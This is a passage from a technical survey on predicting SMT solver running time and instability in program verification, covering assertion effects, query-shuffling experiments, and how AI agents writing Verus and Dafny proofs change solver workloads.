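The first addition, the assertion that ub ≤ ub', can reduce repeated case splits. If j₀ < i, the invariant gives a[j₀] ≤ ub, and the solver must still show that ub ≤ ub'. Without the assertion, it considers both outcomes of the `if`, where ub' is either a larger element or the old bound. With the assertion, it needs no case split for this goal, but it must still split to prove the assertion itself, so a single use saves almost nothing. If ten later goals depended on ub ≤ ub', the solver could split once instead of ten times. A lemma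 call with the same conclusion would have the same effect.

An assertion can also determine whether a proof succeeds, as in the earlier example where asserting `is_even(s[3])` supplied the term that a trigger needed. A runtime predictor would have to account for one such line turning a failing query into a quick proof.

The fifteen assertions in the last row of the table show the burden. The invariant now matches 17 terms instead of 2, so the solver adds 17 instances of it, of which it needs one. The effect is larger for facts about pairs. Suppose the function also requires the vector to be sorted:

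```
for all p, q:   0 ≤ p ≤ q < len(a)   →   a[p] ≤ a[q]
```

If the trigger is the pair a[p], a[q], every ordered pair of a[…] terms can produce an instance. Two terms give 4 instances and 17 terms give 289. None of them is needed. A modern solver would process 289 simple instances quickly, but real queries contain many such facts, and some instances create new terms that match further triggers.

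A careful author would naturally make the second addition, which states that the old elements also respect the new bound. It multiplies the work in another way, because every a[…] term now matches two "for all" facts instead of one. A lemma whose conclusion is a "for all" statement adds another fact to match each time the author calls it with different values.

Extra assertions also change the mix of queries. Suppose each obligation goes to the solver as its own query, and the original three take 1 second each. The author adds fifteen assertions that take 0.1 seconds each, and the preservation query slows to 2 seconds. Verifying the function now takes 5.5 seconds instead of 3, but the average time per query falls from 1 second to about 0.3. Reporting only the average would make the longer proof look easier for the solver. Dafny batches assertions by default, so the same lines would appear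 there as a single larger query.

Bai and colleagues added the 49 "for all" facts about collections to human-written Verus projects and removed the assertions this made unnecessary. About 2% of functions took twice as long to verify. The worst slowdown in each project was between 3 and 19 times, and one function went from 3.5 seconds to 43.6. Most functions changed much less. If AI-written annotations behave the same way, they could have little effect on a typical query but make a few far slower, and those few would dominate a PAR-2 score.

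This experiment added facts and removed assertions at the same time, so it doesn't isolate the assertions' effect on verification time. Bai and colleagues observe that fewer assertions don't necessarily make verification faster, and leave the question for later work.

Bakšys and colleagues also found that small changes in the order of assertions made some proofs fail. One successful proof in their study consists only of assertions that 195 is odd and that 4, 6, 10, 12 and 16 are even. The solver could compute these facts itself, so if the assertions help, it must be through the terms they add or through a chance effect on the search.

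### Whether symbol counts would reveal the difference

In VeruSAGE-Bench, Sonnet 4.5's median proof was 15 lines longer than the median human proof, though the median difference between human and machine proofs of the same code could be another number. If each extra line of proof added four lines to the query, 15 lines would add 60, or 1% of the roughly 6,000 in the upper-bound query. The deepest nesting would probably stay the same, and the number of "for all" statements might too.

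Selectors such as MachSMT and SMT-Select Lite rely mainly on counts of this kind, so they would plausibly give nearly the same prediction for both proofs even when the solver's search is very different. No published experiment has tested this.

If every training query came from one version of Verus with the same axioms, a predictor could still learn to ignore the large prelude and respond to the small differences that remain. This would be harder for a predictor trained on many tools, because 60 lines are very little compared with the differences between tools.

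A second problem would remain even if the counts were exact. Compare two sets of fifteen assertions, with k running from 0 to 14:

```
k < i  →  a[k] ≤ ub         fifteen new terms
k < i  →  a[i] ≤ ub'        no new terms
```

Both sets are true and use the same operators the same number of times, so an operator count cannot distinguish them. With the sortedness condition, the first set raises the number of possible instances from 4 to 289, while the second leaves it at 4. A graph-based selector might distinguish them if it represents every occurrence of a[i] by a single node.

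The hypothesis would be wrong if the solver usually processed the additional instances in a few milliseconds, because a predictor could then safely ignore them. VeruSAGE-Bench has two accepted proofs for each of 688 functions. Running Z3 on both proofs and comparing the change in its running time with the change in a predictor's estimate would test the hypothesis directly.

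## Experiments that rewrite queries without changing their meaning

Two queries with the same symbol counts and the same meaning can still behave very differently in a solver. Chen and Furia (2018), in *Robustness Testing of Intermediate Verifiers*, give a tiny example in Boogie, the intermediate language into which Dafny translates programs. It has five declarations:

```
function h
axiom:         for all x, y:  x > y  →  h(x) > y
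array a
axiom:         for all i:  0 ≤ i  →  a[i] < a[i + 1]
procedure p:   given i ≥ 0, return h(a[i + 1]), which must exceed a[i]
```

The procedure is correct because the second axiom gives a[i + 1] > a[i], and the first then gives h(a[i + 1]) > a[i]. The order of declarations has no meaning in Boogie, but Boogie verified the program in 60 of the 120 orders and rejected the other 60. Chen and Furia found no simple rule that separates the two groups. When they translated the program for Why3, which also called Z3, all 120 versions verified, so the cause is probably Boogie's encoding and not Z3 alone. A predictor that counts symbols would receive the same input for all 120 orders, so its expected accuracy could not exceed 50%.

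Instability is a large change in solver time or outcome after a change to the query that preserves its meaning. Researchers measure it by running the solver on many such variants of a query. In an early study, *Exploring Predictability of SAT/SMT Solvers* (2010), Brummayer, Oe and Stump calculated the standard deviation of solver times over 50 variants of each Boolean formula.

### Mariposa's method and results

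The standard tool for verification queries is *Mariposa* (Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues, 2023). It shuffles a query's top-level statements (its axioms, assumptions and negated goal), renames its symbols, or changes only the solver's random seed. Shuffling and renaming imitate ordinary edits, such as moving a lemma or renaming a function.

Mariposa makes 60 variants of each kind, gives the solver 60 seconds per variant and records the share that the solver proves. It labels a query unsolvable if the share is below 5%, stable if it is at least 95%, and unstable in between. Each label has to pass a statistical test at 95% confidence, which is why 60 variants are enough. If the true success rate were only 95%, 60 successes in a row would happen about 4.6% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). If the successful runs average 48 seconds or more, Mariposa does not call the query unstable, because the failures may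 only mean that the time limit was too short.

Zhou and colleagues applied this to 17,043 queries from six finished projects. With the newest Z3 at the time, 2.6% were unstable. The highest rate was 5.0%, in the Dafny version of the security system Komodo. Another team's partial reimplementation of Komodo, in a restricted logic that solvers can always decide in principle, had a rate of 0.5%. vWasm had almost no unstable queries, but its developers had worked hard to achieve this by turning off non-linear arithmetic, keeping background lemmas to a minimum and picking triggers by hand.

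Shuffling exposed the most instability. Among the unstable queries in the Dafny version of Komodo, 36.9% were unstable only under shuffling, 6.8% only under renaming and 3.9% only under reseeding. Raising the time limit to 150 seconds left the share of unstable queries about the same.

The original query usually took about as long as the median variant, and in Komodo the two were generally within 50% of each other. The names and orderings that developers chose were therefore not especially lucky. If a language model wrote the same proof with different names and a different order of lemmas, the typical solver time should barely change, though the few unstable queries could succeed or fail. Zhou and colleagues also warn that finished projects probably understate the problem, because developers repair their most unstable proofs before release. An AI agent's drafts would still contain such proofs.

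### Slower queries vary more

A success rate depends on the time limit. If a query's variants take anywhere from 1 to 50 seconds, it is perfectly stable under a 60-second limit and unstable under a 20-second one. Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, use the coefficient of variation instead, which is the standard deviation of the running times divided by their mean:

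```
CV = σ / μ
```

They call a query unstable when they are 95% confident that its CV is at least 1, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. They can't compute the CV properly if some variants time out, so in those cases they use a simplified version of Mariposa's success rate instead.

Evans and colleagues ran cvc5 and Z3 on 60,000 rewritten queries, with a 20-minute limit. The queries come from the model checker ESBMC, the symbolic execution engine KLEE and the 2025 solver competition. The ESBMC and KLEE queries are from the Sibyl data, which SMTgazer's transfer tests also used. The rewrites only reorder the statements and standardise all names, so every variant of a query has the same symbol counts. They drew one sample at random and another from "hard" queries, on which at least one solver had timed out. The table gives the share of unstable queries.

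| Source | Solver | Random queries | Hard queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | Z3 | 8% | 29% |
| Model checking | cvc5 | 6% | 9% |
| Competition | Z3 | 5% | 14% |
| Competition | cvc5 | 6% | 12% |
| Symbolic execution | Z3 | 0% | 1% |
| Symbolic execution | cvc5 | 9% | 7% |

Each figure is based on 100 to 150 queries, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. The hard sample may also exaggerate the contrast. Selecting queries by their timeouts tends to select unstable ones, because a query with erratic running times is more likely to have timed out once than a query that is always quick. None of these rates is comparable with Mariposa's 2.6%, because Mariposa used a different definition and a much shorter time limit.

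Evans and colleagues also found that, among queries whose variants all finished, the CV rose with the mean running time (p < 0.001). Since the CV already divides the spread by the mean, the spread must grow faster than the running time. If a model's annotations make queries slower, their times may therefore also become harder to predict. This is only a guess, because the study found a correlation across different queries and did not test whether slowing down a given query increases its variation.

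### The error floor

A model that uses only symbol counts must return a single estimate for every ordering of a query. Suppose a query has ten orderings, of which eight take 2 seconds and two take 50. The estimate with the smallest squared error is the mean:

```
best estimate:       (8 · 2 + 2 · 50) / 10               =  11.6 s
root-mean-square
error:               √( (8 · 9.6² + 2 · 38.4²) / 10 )    =  19.2 s
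```

The best possible estimate is wrong by 9.6 seconds on eight orderings and by 38.4 seconds on the other two. More training data cannot reduce this error, because the counts contain nothing that tells the orderings apart. In general, for features x and running time t,

```
mean squared error  ≥  E[ Var(t | x) ]
```

The right-hand side is the variance in running time among queries with the same features, averaged over the workload. It limits the accuracy of every model that uses only those features, whoever wrote the code. A model that takes the statements in order as input might do better, although the results for the 120 orderings of Chen and Furia's program give little reason to expect it.

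The size of the floor depends on how many queries are unstable. If 2.6% of queries behaved like the example and the rest did not vary, the floor over the whole set would be √0.026 × 19.2, or about 3.1 seconds. If the unstable share doubled, the floor would rise to 4.4 seconds. So if AI-written code produced twice as many unstable queries, even the best possible count-based predictor would score worse on it.

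Selectors face a similar limit. If a second solver takes 20 seconds on every ordering of the same query, a count-based selector does best by always choosing the first solver, which averages 11.6 seconds. The virtual best solver switches to the second solver for the two slow orderings and averages 5.6 seconds, and the selector cannot close any of that gap. The competition scrambles each formula before the solvers run, so each recorded time is one draw from a distribution like this. Some of the gap that selectors failed to close in earlier tests may therefore be impossible for any count-based method to close, though how much is unknown.

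### Whether extra context makes queries less stable

Language models' proofs are often longer than human ones, which might make their queries less stable. In an appendix, Bai and colleagues report running Mariposa on three versions of four Verus projects: the original, one from which their tool had deleted the assertions that the proofs did not need, and one with the 49 background facts about collections added before the tool deleted assertions. The table counts unstable queries.

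| Project | Queries | Original | Fewer assertions | Fewer assertions, more background facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronKV | 363 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Splinter | 1,472 | 5 | 21 | 20 |
| Anvil | 316 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| CapybaraKV | 724 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Total | 2,875 | 7 | 31 | 25 |

Bai and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the added facts slightly increased instability in most projects. The middle column suggests another reading, because nearly all of the increase appeared when assertions were deleted. The projects with more background facts had slightly fewer unstable queries than those that had only lost assertions.

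The tool's method weakens that conclusion. It checks each deletion with a single verification run, so it can accept a proof that now works in only some orderings, and removing so many hints probably leaves many proofs close to failure. A person or model writing a short proof doesn't keep removing hints until the proof nearly fails.

Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2024) give evidence for the opposite view in *Context Pruning for More Robust SMT-based Program Verification*. After a successful proof, Z3 can list the statements it used, called the unsatisfiable core. In the five Mariposa projects they studied, the core of the median query contained between 0.06% and 3.76% of the query's statements. When they ran Mariposa on the cores alone, 78.3% of the 545 unstable queries became stable, and 99.5% of the stable queries stayed stable. Most of the instability therefore came from statements that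 the proofs never used.

Both results can be true because reducing a query to its core removes thousands of unused axioms and keeps every useful hint, while Bai and colleagues' tool removes hints that the solver doesn't strictly need but that may still help. As with solver time, the content of a model's additions probably matters more than the amount, but neither experiment tested this on a model's additions.

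### Attempts to make solver times repeatable

The core of a query is unknown until the solver has proved it, so the context-pruning paper introduces Shake, a preprocessor that estimates which statements are relevant. Shake starts with the set of symbols in the goal, finds the statements that share them, adds those statements' symbols to the set and repeats. It includes a "for all" statement only if the symbols of at least one of its triggers are already in the set. It then drops the statements furthest from the goal. Shake typically makes the context 3 to 10 times smaller and reduces instability by 29% on Z3 and 41% on cvc5, well short of the reductions achieved with the true cores.

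Another approach is to rewrite every query into a standard form first. Amrollahi, Preiner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards SMT Solver Stability via Input Normalization*, show that a perfect method exists, one that would turn all variants of a query into the same text. But it is at least as hard as graph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. They settle for an approximation, which replaces names with placeholders in order of appearance:

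```
x + y < x · z      becomes      @1 + @2 < @1 · @3
```

The program sorts statements by these patterns and breaks ties by where each symbol occurs elsewhere in the query. It then renames every symbol and sorts again.

Amrollahi and colleagues made ten variants of each of nearly 58,000 queries. For each of the ten sets of variants, they added up the PAR-2 scores in each category. Normalising the queries reduced the spread among the ten totals in every category and took less than 0.8% of the total time. For Z3 on the Dafny version of Komodo, the median absolute deviation fell from 264 seconds to 60. On DICE*, it fell only from 559 to 545, and the average PAR-2 total got 19% worse. In four of the six Mariposa families, the ten variants were still ten different texts after normalising.

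Even perfect normalisation would only make a query's time repeatable. In the ten-ordering example, the standard form would always take 2 seconds or always take 50, and we still could not tell which from the symbol counts. An edit to the proof could also change how the statements sort, moving the query from a fast order to a slow one.

Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, in *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (2025), suspect that much instability comes from ordinary engineering faults and can be fixed. They traced six of 11 unstable queries to solver bugs, two to unsuitable settings, and three to triggers that interacted with Z3's filtering of irrelevant facts in ways the users hadn't expected. They did not choose the queries systematically, so the results don't show what share of unstable queries have such causes. Each diagnosis took several person-days. *Cazamariposas* (2025), by Zhou,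 Shah and colleagues, automates the diagnosis and repair of individual unstable proofs.

A year later Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues (2026), in *A Deeper Look at Depth*, fixed one common cause. To stop trigger matching from running forever, Z3 gives each term a depth. Terms in the input have depth 0. A term that comes from a "for all" statement gets the depth of the term that matched plus a weight attached to the statement, and Z3 refuses any step that would exceed a limit. In this example both "for all" statements have the trigger f(x), and the limit is 3:

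```
for all x:  f(x + 1) > f(x)                  weight 1
for all x:  f(f(x)) > f(x + 2) > f(x)        weight 3
f(0) > 0
f(3) < 0
```

Applying the first statement three times gives 0 < f(0) < f(1) < f(2) < f(3), which contradicts the last line. This way, f(2) has depth 2, so the final step reaches depth 3 and Z3 allows it. But the second statement can produce f(2) directly from f(0), at depth 3. If Z3 applies the second statement first and keeps that depth, the final step would reach depth 4, so Z3 blocks it and returns "unknown".

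The fix records the smallest depth found so far, and Z3 has included it since version 5.0. Cebeci and colleagues tested it on 55 queries from the part of the Mariposa benchmark that had been unstable in both old and new versions of Z3, running 100 versions of each query. Across the 5,500 runs, "unknown" answers fell from 489 to 29. Timeouts, which are the larger problem for forecasting running times, hardly changed, going from 1,813 to 1,779.

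### Solver upgrades

Improvements like this one also make a predictor's old training data less accurate, because timings from before Z3 5.0 include "unknown" answers for some queries that the current version would prove.

Solver upgrades can also make queries unstable. In the Mariposa study, 285 queries were stable under Z3 4.8.5, from 2019, and unstable under 4.8.8, from 2020. Zhou and colleagues searched the 1,453 source changes between the two versions for the one that had destabilised each query. Two edits, which together added only 26 lines of code, accounted for 192 of the 285. Both affected the order in which Z3 arranges the alternatives in an "or" statement. More recently, a Verus upgrade described by Shah and colleagues broke proofs in six dependent projects.

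In these cases the query stays the same but its running time changes, which is concept shift even though the author is the same. A predictor therefore needs new timings after such an upgrade, and a test on AI-written code has to keep the version of Z3 fixed. Regular public measurements would help show when an upgrade has made a solver less stable. Shah, Zhou and colleagues proposed in *Instability Track for SMT-COMP* (2025) that the annual competition score solvers on stability as well as speed.

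### Separating the author from chance

None of these experiments isolates the effect of AI authorship. Programs generated the variants, and no study compared the instability of AI-written and human-written proofs of the same code.

Mariposa's method could support such a comparison, and the error floor shows why timing each proof once would not be enough. Suppose a human's proof and a model's proof of the same function each take 2 seconds in 80% of orderings and 50 seconds in the rest, so that who wrote the proof has no effect on solver time. If a researcher timed each proof once, in the order in which it happened to be written, the two times would differ by 48 seconds in 32% of such comparisons (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Running dozens of variants of each proof would show that the two distributions are the same.

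## Reports from AI agents writing verified programs

An AI agent usually writes a proof over several attempts, proposing annotations, running the verifier, reading the errors and editing the file until the proof succeeds or the agent gives up. The solver therefore receives every unsuccessful draft as well as the final version. The training data for a predictor trained on verification projects contains only final versions, because Z3 had already solved those queries before anyone collected them.

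### Failed attempts in VeruSAGE-Bench

Yang and colleagues used a simple version of this loop. For each task, they gave a general coding agent the file and a short prompt to add annotations, run Verus and keep editing until no errors remained. The agent could search a copy of Verus' standard library and run the tool that caught forbidden changes.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's first attempt was correct for 21 of the 688 tasks it solved, or 3%. It ran Verus 10.4 times per task on average, and 50 times on one task. If every solved task ended with a single successful run, about 8% of its runs were on finished proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged more than 16 runs per task on the 460 tasks from which Yang and colleagues had removed the human experts' helper lemmas.

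The number of runs also depends on the software around the model. Yang and colleagues built a second agent that makes one small repair at a time, choosing from more than 16 specialised methods. With this agent, Sonnet 4.5 averaged 24.1 runs per task and solved 67% of the tasks, compared with 81% with the first agent. The second agent sometimes keeps a draft with more errors than the previous one, because splitting a hard assertion into cases can be progress. Two teams using the same model could therefore send Z3 quite different mixes of drafts.

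### From failed runs to failed queries

Most queries in a failed run may still succeed. Suppose a function has ten obligations, each sent as its own query, and an agent needs ten runs to prove it, with one obligation failing in each of the first nine. Then 90% of the runs fail, but only 9 of the 100 queries. If a proved query takes 0.5 seconds and a failed one runs until a 10-second limit, the nine failed queries take 90 of the 135.5 seconds, or about two-thirds of the solver's time. A predictor trained on finished proofs could be accurate on 91% of these queries and still badly underestimate total solver time.

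Other failed runs never reach the solver. Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026), in *TLA-Verus*, worked with specifications in TLA+, a language for modelling distributed systems such as databases. They translated the specifications into Verus twice, once with a conventional program and once with a language model, and an agent based on Claude Opus then proved the same 492 properties in both versions. For the language model's translations, the average proof took:

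- 1.62 successful Verus runs
- 0.32 runs in which verification failed
- 1.19 runs with trigger errors
- 0.26 runs with names that Verus could not resolve

Trigger and name errors are compile errors, which normally stop Verus before it calls Z3. Among the runs that reached verification, about 84% succeeded.

This is nearly the reverse of the estimate for VeruSAGE-Bench, but the two studies used different models, agents and tasks. Strelbytska and colleagues also drew their sample from properties that the agent had already proved in the other translation, which favours easy ones. In a separate test on 40 properties, models had up to ten attempts to write each proof. Claude Opus 5 needed 1.1 on average, while the weakest models nearly always used all ten. The share of failed drafts therefore depends heavily on how strong the model is, and could fall as models improve or rise as people give them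 harder programs.

Small programs also need few attempts. Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (*Loop Invariant Generation*, 2025) ran the loop on 133 short C programs. OpenAI's o1 proposed a correct invariant for every program on its first attempt, while the smaller o3-mini needed 183 proposals, 50 of which failed. The queries involved only linear integer arithmetic, so Z3 could refute a false invariant with a concrete counterexample. For example, it rejected `sn = i − 1` with the values i = 0, size = −2 and sn = −1, and the model used these values to correct the invariant. Z3 seldom refutes a false Verus obligation so clearly. Failed drafts of small arithmetic programs may therefore tend to produce quick "satisfiable" answers, while failed drafts of larger systems more often end in "unknown" or a timeout.

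### Wrong or only slow

Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, used Claude to verify a doubly linked list in Rust with Verus. Functions with large proofs occasionally exceeded Z3's resource limit, and the resulting error made it hard to tell whether the proof was wrong or Z3 had only reached the limit. They also describe triggers so specific that they never match. Verus then reports only that it cannot prove the postcondition, and the user has to inspect a log of the facts that Z3 instantiated to find the cause.

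Because of this ambiguity, the agent doesn't know whether to correct the statement or split the proof into smaller pieces. Anyone training a predictor on the agent's drafts has only a censored running time and can't tell whether a longer limit would have produced a proof. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) cites the lack of useful diagnostics from SMT-based verifiers as a reason for using the proof assistant Lean instead.

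An agent's drafts may also be easier for the solver than the finished proof. During Antoneac and colleagues' experiment, the number of `assume` statements, which Verus accepts without proof, fell from 75 to 11. Each `assume` removes an obligation and gives the solver an extra fact to use, so Z3 has more to prove as the agent replaces them with proofs.

In *Quokka*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined how often a timeout means that a model's annotation is wrong. They asked nine models for one loop invariant for each of 866 C programs from a software verification competition. Ultimate Automizer, the verifier behind the ABV formulas in SMT-LIB, then checked in parallel whether the invariant holds and whether the program's assertion follows if the invariant is assumed. People had written most or all of the programs for the competition, so only the invariants are known to be machine-written.

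In a breakdown of GPT-5.2's failures, the verifier refuted 56 invariants and timed out on one or both checks in 490 cases. Wei and colleagues examined 50 timeouts from the three best models by hand:

| What they found | Cases |
|---|---|
| The invariant was false | 7 |
| It repeated the program's assertion, exactly or nearly | 23 |
| It was true but trivial | 9 |
| It was strong, but verification still timed out | 5 |
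| The program's own assertion was false | 6 |

Only 14% of these timeouts involved a false invariant. In one case the model proposed `c == y` for two variables that both start at 0 and increase by 1 on every pass. A person can prove this in a line, but the verifier timed out. The loop also adds y⁵ to a third variable, and this arithmetic may have caused the timeout even though it isn't part of the invariant. A predictor that used only the invariant as input couldn't account for this arithmetic.

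Better models also had much lower average verification times. With a 500-second limit, the average was 309.9 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B, which solved 342 programs, and 105.1 seconds for GPT-5.2, which solved 710. If each unsolved program counts as 500 seconds, the average on the solved ones was almost the same:

```
Llama-3.1-8B:   (866 · 309.9 − 524 · 500) / 342   ≈  18.6 s
GPT-5.2:        (866 · 105.1 − 156 · 500) / 710   ≈  18.3 s
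```

The times include the model's response time, about a second for GPT-5.2. The programs GPT-5.2 solved probably include harder ones, so the two groups aren't fully comparable. Still, almost all the difference in the overall average comes from the share of timeouts. A predictor trained on one model's invariants could therefore be far off on another's, even if it estimated the times of successful runs correctly.

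### Thirty-seven algorithms in Dafny

Wesselink and colleagues give the most detailed figures on how agents change solver runtime. They used Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 to verify 37 published algorithms in Dafny, most of them for graphs. The result has more than 74,000 lines and 2,351 lemmas (the entries in the results table add up to 2,371). The longest proof, for an algorithm that tests whether a graph stays connected after any two nodes are removed, has 9,731 lines.

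A person first approves the algorithm and its specification, which the agent may not change afterwards. Before using Dafny, the agent tests its invariants on random inputs in a Python version of the program. In the upper-bound loop, the wrong invariant with j ≤ i would fail on any vector whose first element is positive. A second test changes a real program state in a way that keeps the invariant true, runs one pass of the loop and checks whether the invariant still holds. This finds invariants that are true in practice but too weak to prove by induction. Both tests should reduce the number of unprovable queries sent to Z3.

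While proving the obligations and later restructuring the proof, the agent measures how many resource units Z3 uses, to find the parts that use the most. If an obligation still fails after the agent has tried every performance technique, the agent tests the statement again. In all seven such cases that Wesselink and colleagues examined, the statement was false. This is consistent with the *Quokka* result, because the *Quokka* timeouts came from single attempts, while these obligations had still failed after many attempts to make the proof easier.

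The largest reported saving was in the Lengauer–Tarjan algorithm, which finds the nodes that every path from a starting point to a given node must pass through. Its main method contained many invariants and other conditions with "for all" statements, and Z3 could use all of them in every query. The agent hid the definitions of these conditions, leaving Z3 only their names, and moved the reasoning into lemmas that each revealed only the definitions it needed. Hiding only some of the definitions had left 36 timeouts.

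| Lengauer–Tarjan, main method | Some definitions hidden | All hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Obligations | 644 | 271 |
| Timeouts | 36 | 0 |
| Resource units | 2,098 million | 144 million |
| Units per obligation | 3.3 million | 0.5 million |

The method has fewer obligations, and each takes Z3 less work on average. The full reduction could be even larger, because the timeouts stopped Z3 before it finished. But some of the proof moved into lemmas, which Dafny verifies separately.

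A second technique checks each assertion in its own query instead of in Dafny's usual batches. For one version of the Bron–Kerbosch algorithm, which finds groups of nodes that are all connected to each other, this reduced solver work from 113.2 million resource units to 5.2 million. But separate queries can repeat work that a batch would do once. With Borůvka's algorithm, which finds the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a graph, Z3 ran out of memory when it checked the main method's assertions separately. Separate checking succeeded only after the agent hid part of the method's context. Wesselink and colleagues therefore measure each declaration to decide whether to check its assertions separately.

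The record of interventions behind these examples is still incomplete, and the study doesn't measure how much each part of the workflow contributed overall. No human team verified the same algorithms for comparison. All 37 algorithms are well known, so the models had probably seen descriptions of them, and perhaps proofs, during training.

Verification times varied widely within the collection. The proof of the Schorr–Waite algorithm has 380 lines and took 25.6 seconds, while the proof of Fleury's algorithm has 1,422 lines and took 3.8 seconds. The same workflow produced both proofs, but the first took 67 seconds per thousand lines and the second took 2.7. A proof's length and the fact that an AI agent wrote it would therefore be poor predictors of its verification time.

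### Agents that optimise for solver cost

An agent that measures resource units and rewrites whatever uses many of them changes the distribution of queries it produces. Its finished proofs could then need less solver work than its first drafts, and possibly less than proofs by people who stopped as soon as everything verified. Human developers also tune proofs, as the vWasm team did, but an agent can repeat the process on hundreds of methods with little human effort.

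As a result, a predictor trained on ordinary human proofs might overestimate the solver time for an optimised AI proof. One trained only on finished AI proofs might underestimate the time for drafts, because its training data would exclude drafts like those that caused 36 timeouts in a single method. The techniques also change the queries themselves. Hiding definitions leaves fewer "for all" statements in a query, and separate checks split one large query into many small ones. A predictor that counts symbols might handle these changes well, because the counts rise and fall with solver time, but nobody has tested this on the 37 proofs.

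Some workflows don't try to reduce solver time. Yang and colleagues asked their agent only for a proof without errors. Faria and colleagues allowed up to nine rounds of repair and stopped as soon as the program verified. AI-written proofs therefore include at least two kinds, those optimised for solver time and those only required to verify, and these could differ more from each other than AI-written proofs differ from human-written ones. Reductions in solver time may also be specific to the solver, since an agent that measures its work with one version of Z3 gets no feedback on how the proof performs in cvc5.

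Strelbytska and colleagues also measured how much work the solver did on AI-written specifications. Z3 used 14% fewer resource units and made 27% fewer instantiations on the language model's translations than on those from the conventional program. The proofs were about equally long. For the 40 properties they used to test models, the language model's specifications were 45% longer, so a predictor based on file size would probably have predicted more work.

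Triggers may explain the result. The conventional program wrote three times as many "for all" statements as the language model, and in 47% of its translations it left Verus to choose triggers for six or more of them. The language model left none for Verus to choose in 80% of its translations. This shows that who writes a specification can affect how much work the solver does, even when the property stays the same. But the language model was compared with a translation program, and an expert writing by hand might have chosen even better triggers.

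### The same annotations in four solvers

Most of these reports use a single verifier and solver, so they offer little evidence about solver selection. *Evaluating LLM-Generated ACSL Annotations for Formal Verification* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2026) ran four solvers on annotations that language models wrote for C programs. Each model had one attempt per program and received no feedback from the verifier. The table gives the total number of timeouts.

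| Author of the annotations | Alt-Ergo | CVC4 | cvc5 | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 272 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130 | 13 | 23 | 22 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 92 | 0 | 0 | 77 |

(CVC4 is the predecessor of cvc5.) Each solver processed between 132 and 177 files, depending mainly on the model, so the rows are not directly comparable. However, the gap between Z3's and cvc5's timeout counts differs greatly from row to row. The two solvers had almost the same number of timeouts on DeepSeek's annotations, but on OLMo's annotations, Z3 had 77 and cvc5 had none.

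The solvers' success rates differed much less. On OLMo's annotations, each of the four proved an average of 83.14% of the obligations per file. They probably failed on the same obligations, with CVC4 and cvc5 giving up early and Z3 and Alt-Ergo running until the time limit. PAR-2 penalizes these failures equally however quickly the solver stops, so a selector scored with it would gain nothing by preferring cvc5 on them. A runtime predictor would need to distinguish early failures from timeouts, as would an agent waiting for an answer before its next attempt.

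Beg and colleagues also found that some of the models' annotations were trivially true, so a fast verification run may mean only that there was little to prove. Different models also wrote different specifications for the same programs, so the table does not separate the effect of the model from the difficulty of proving its specifications. Beg and colleagues did not test a predictor or selector on these runs.

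### AI-written code without annotations

Language models write far more ordinary code than annotated code, and verifying ordinary code requires first deciding what to prove. *Viverra* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes both a program and 10 to 85 assertions about it. A bounded model checker, which examines executions up to a fixed number of steps, then tests the assertions one at a time.

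Total verification time ranged from 2.4 seconds for a program that shifts letters to 2,077.6 seconds for a sudoku program. The difference in the number of assertions is too small to account for this range. The first program had at least 10 assertions, so it averaged at most 0.24 seconds per assertion. The second had at most 85, so it averaged at least 24 seconds, or at least 100 times as long. Properties that relate many parts of a program, such as the rows and columns of a sudoku grid, are harder for a bounded model checker to verify than local ones. There are no human-written versions of the programs for comparison, and bounded model checking produces different formulas from those of Dafny and Verus, so these times can't be used to calibrate a predictor for either tool.

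*Agentic Model Checking* (2026) starts from systems code without annotations, including code that language models wrote. Without specifications, a checker cannot examine functions one at a time, and a large program doesn't fit into a single query. Language-model agents therefore write the missing properties and contracts, and a bounded model checker tests them. The queries then depend on where an agent divides the program and what it assumes about each part.

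## Ways to retrain and safeguard predictors

A team whose programs increasingly come from language models can retrain its predictor on the queries these programs produce and limit the harm from wrong predictions in the meantime. No study appears to have tried the methods below on SMT queries from AI-written programs, so the table shows the closest published tests.

| Method | Nearest published test |
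|---|---|
| Logging every query | An agent that calls Z3, but no runtime predictor |
| Detecting a shift | Travelling-salesman problems |
| Reweighting old data | None found for solver runtimes |
| Labelling only some queries | Boolean and other constraint solvers |
| Training on the target domain | SMT queries about computer networks |
| Learning during use | SMT queries from four sources |
| Backup solvers | SMT queries, mostly competition formulas |
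| Prediction intervals | Integer programming |

### Logging every query

Retraining a predictor requires a log of the queries the agent sends to the solver. For each query, the log should include the text, outcome, running time, resource units and time limit. It should also include the verifier and solver versions, because an upgrade can change running times. Logging the project, function, author model and attempt number makes it possible to separate first drafts from finished proofs later, and one model's queries from another's.

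*Sequent-Prover* (2026) keeps a similar log. Its agent writes SMT-LIB formulas and calls Z3 over several turns, and the log records the number of calls, the solver's answers, execution errors and how the attempt ended. When interpreting the answers, *Sequent-Prover* treats "unknown", timeouts, crashes and syntax errors as one category, because none of them settles whether a claim is true. Runtime prediction requires separate categories, because a syntax error involves no solving, an "unknown" may come early, and a timeout gives only a lower bound on the running time.

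An agent that edits one assertion may resend nine other queries unchanged. The log should store each distinct query once, with a count. Otherwise, copies may end up in both the training and test data, as could have happened with the SplinterDB duplicates.

Very large services can't keep a record of every query. Amazon's checker for access policies processes more than a billion SMT queries a day, according to *Zelkova*, a talk about running it. Such a service could keep every timeout and one in a hundred quick successes, as long as it records the sampling rate so that each logged quick success counts as a hundred during training.

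### Detecting a shift

One test for a shift is to mix equal numbers of old and new queries and train a classifier to tell them apart. An accuracy near 50% on queries held back from training means that the classifier found no difference. In the two-solver example, where type 2 queries rise from 5% to 40% of the mix, the best classifier labels every type 1 query "old" and every type 2 query "new". Its accuracy depends on the total variation distance, which was 0.35:

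```
best accuracy = ½ · (1 + TV) = ½ · 1.35 = 67.5%
```

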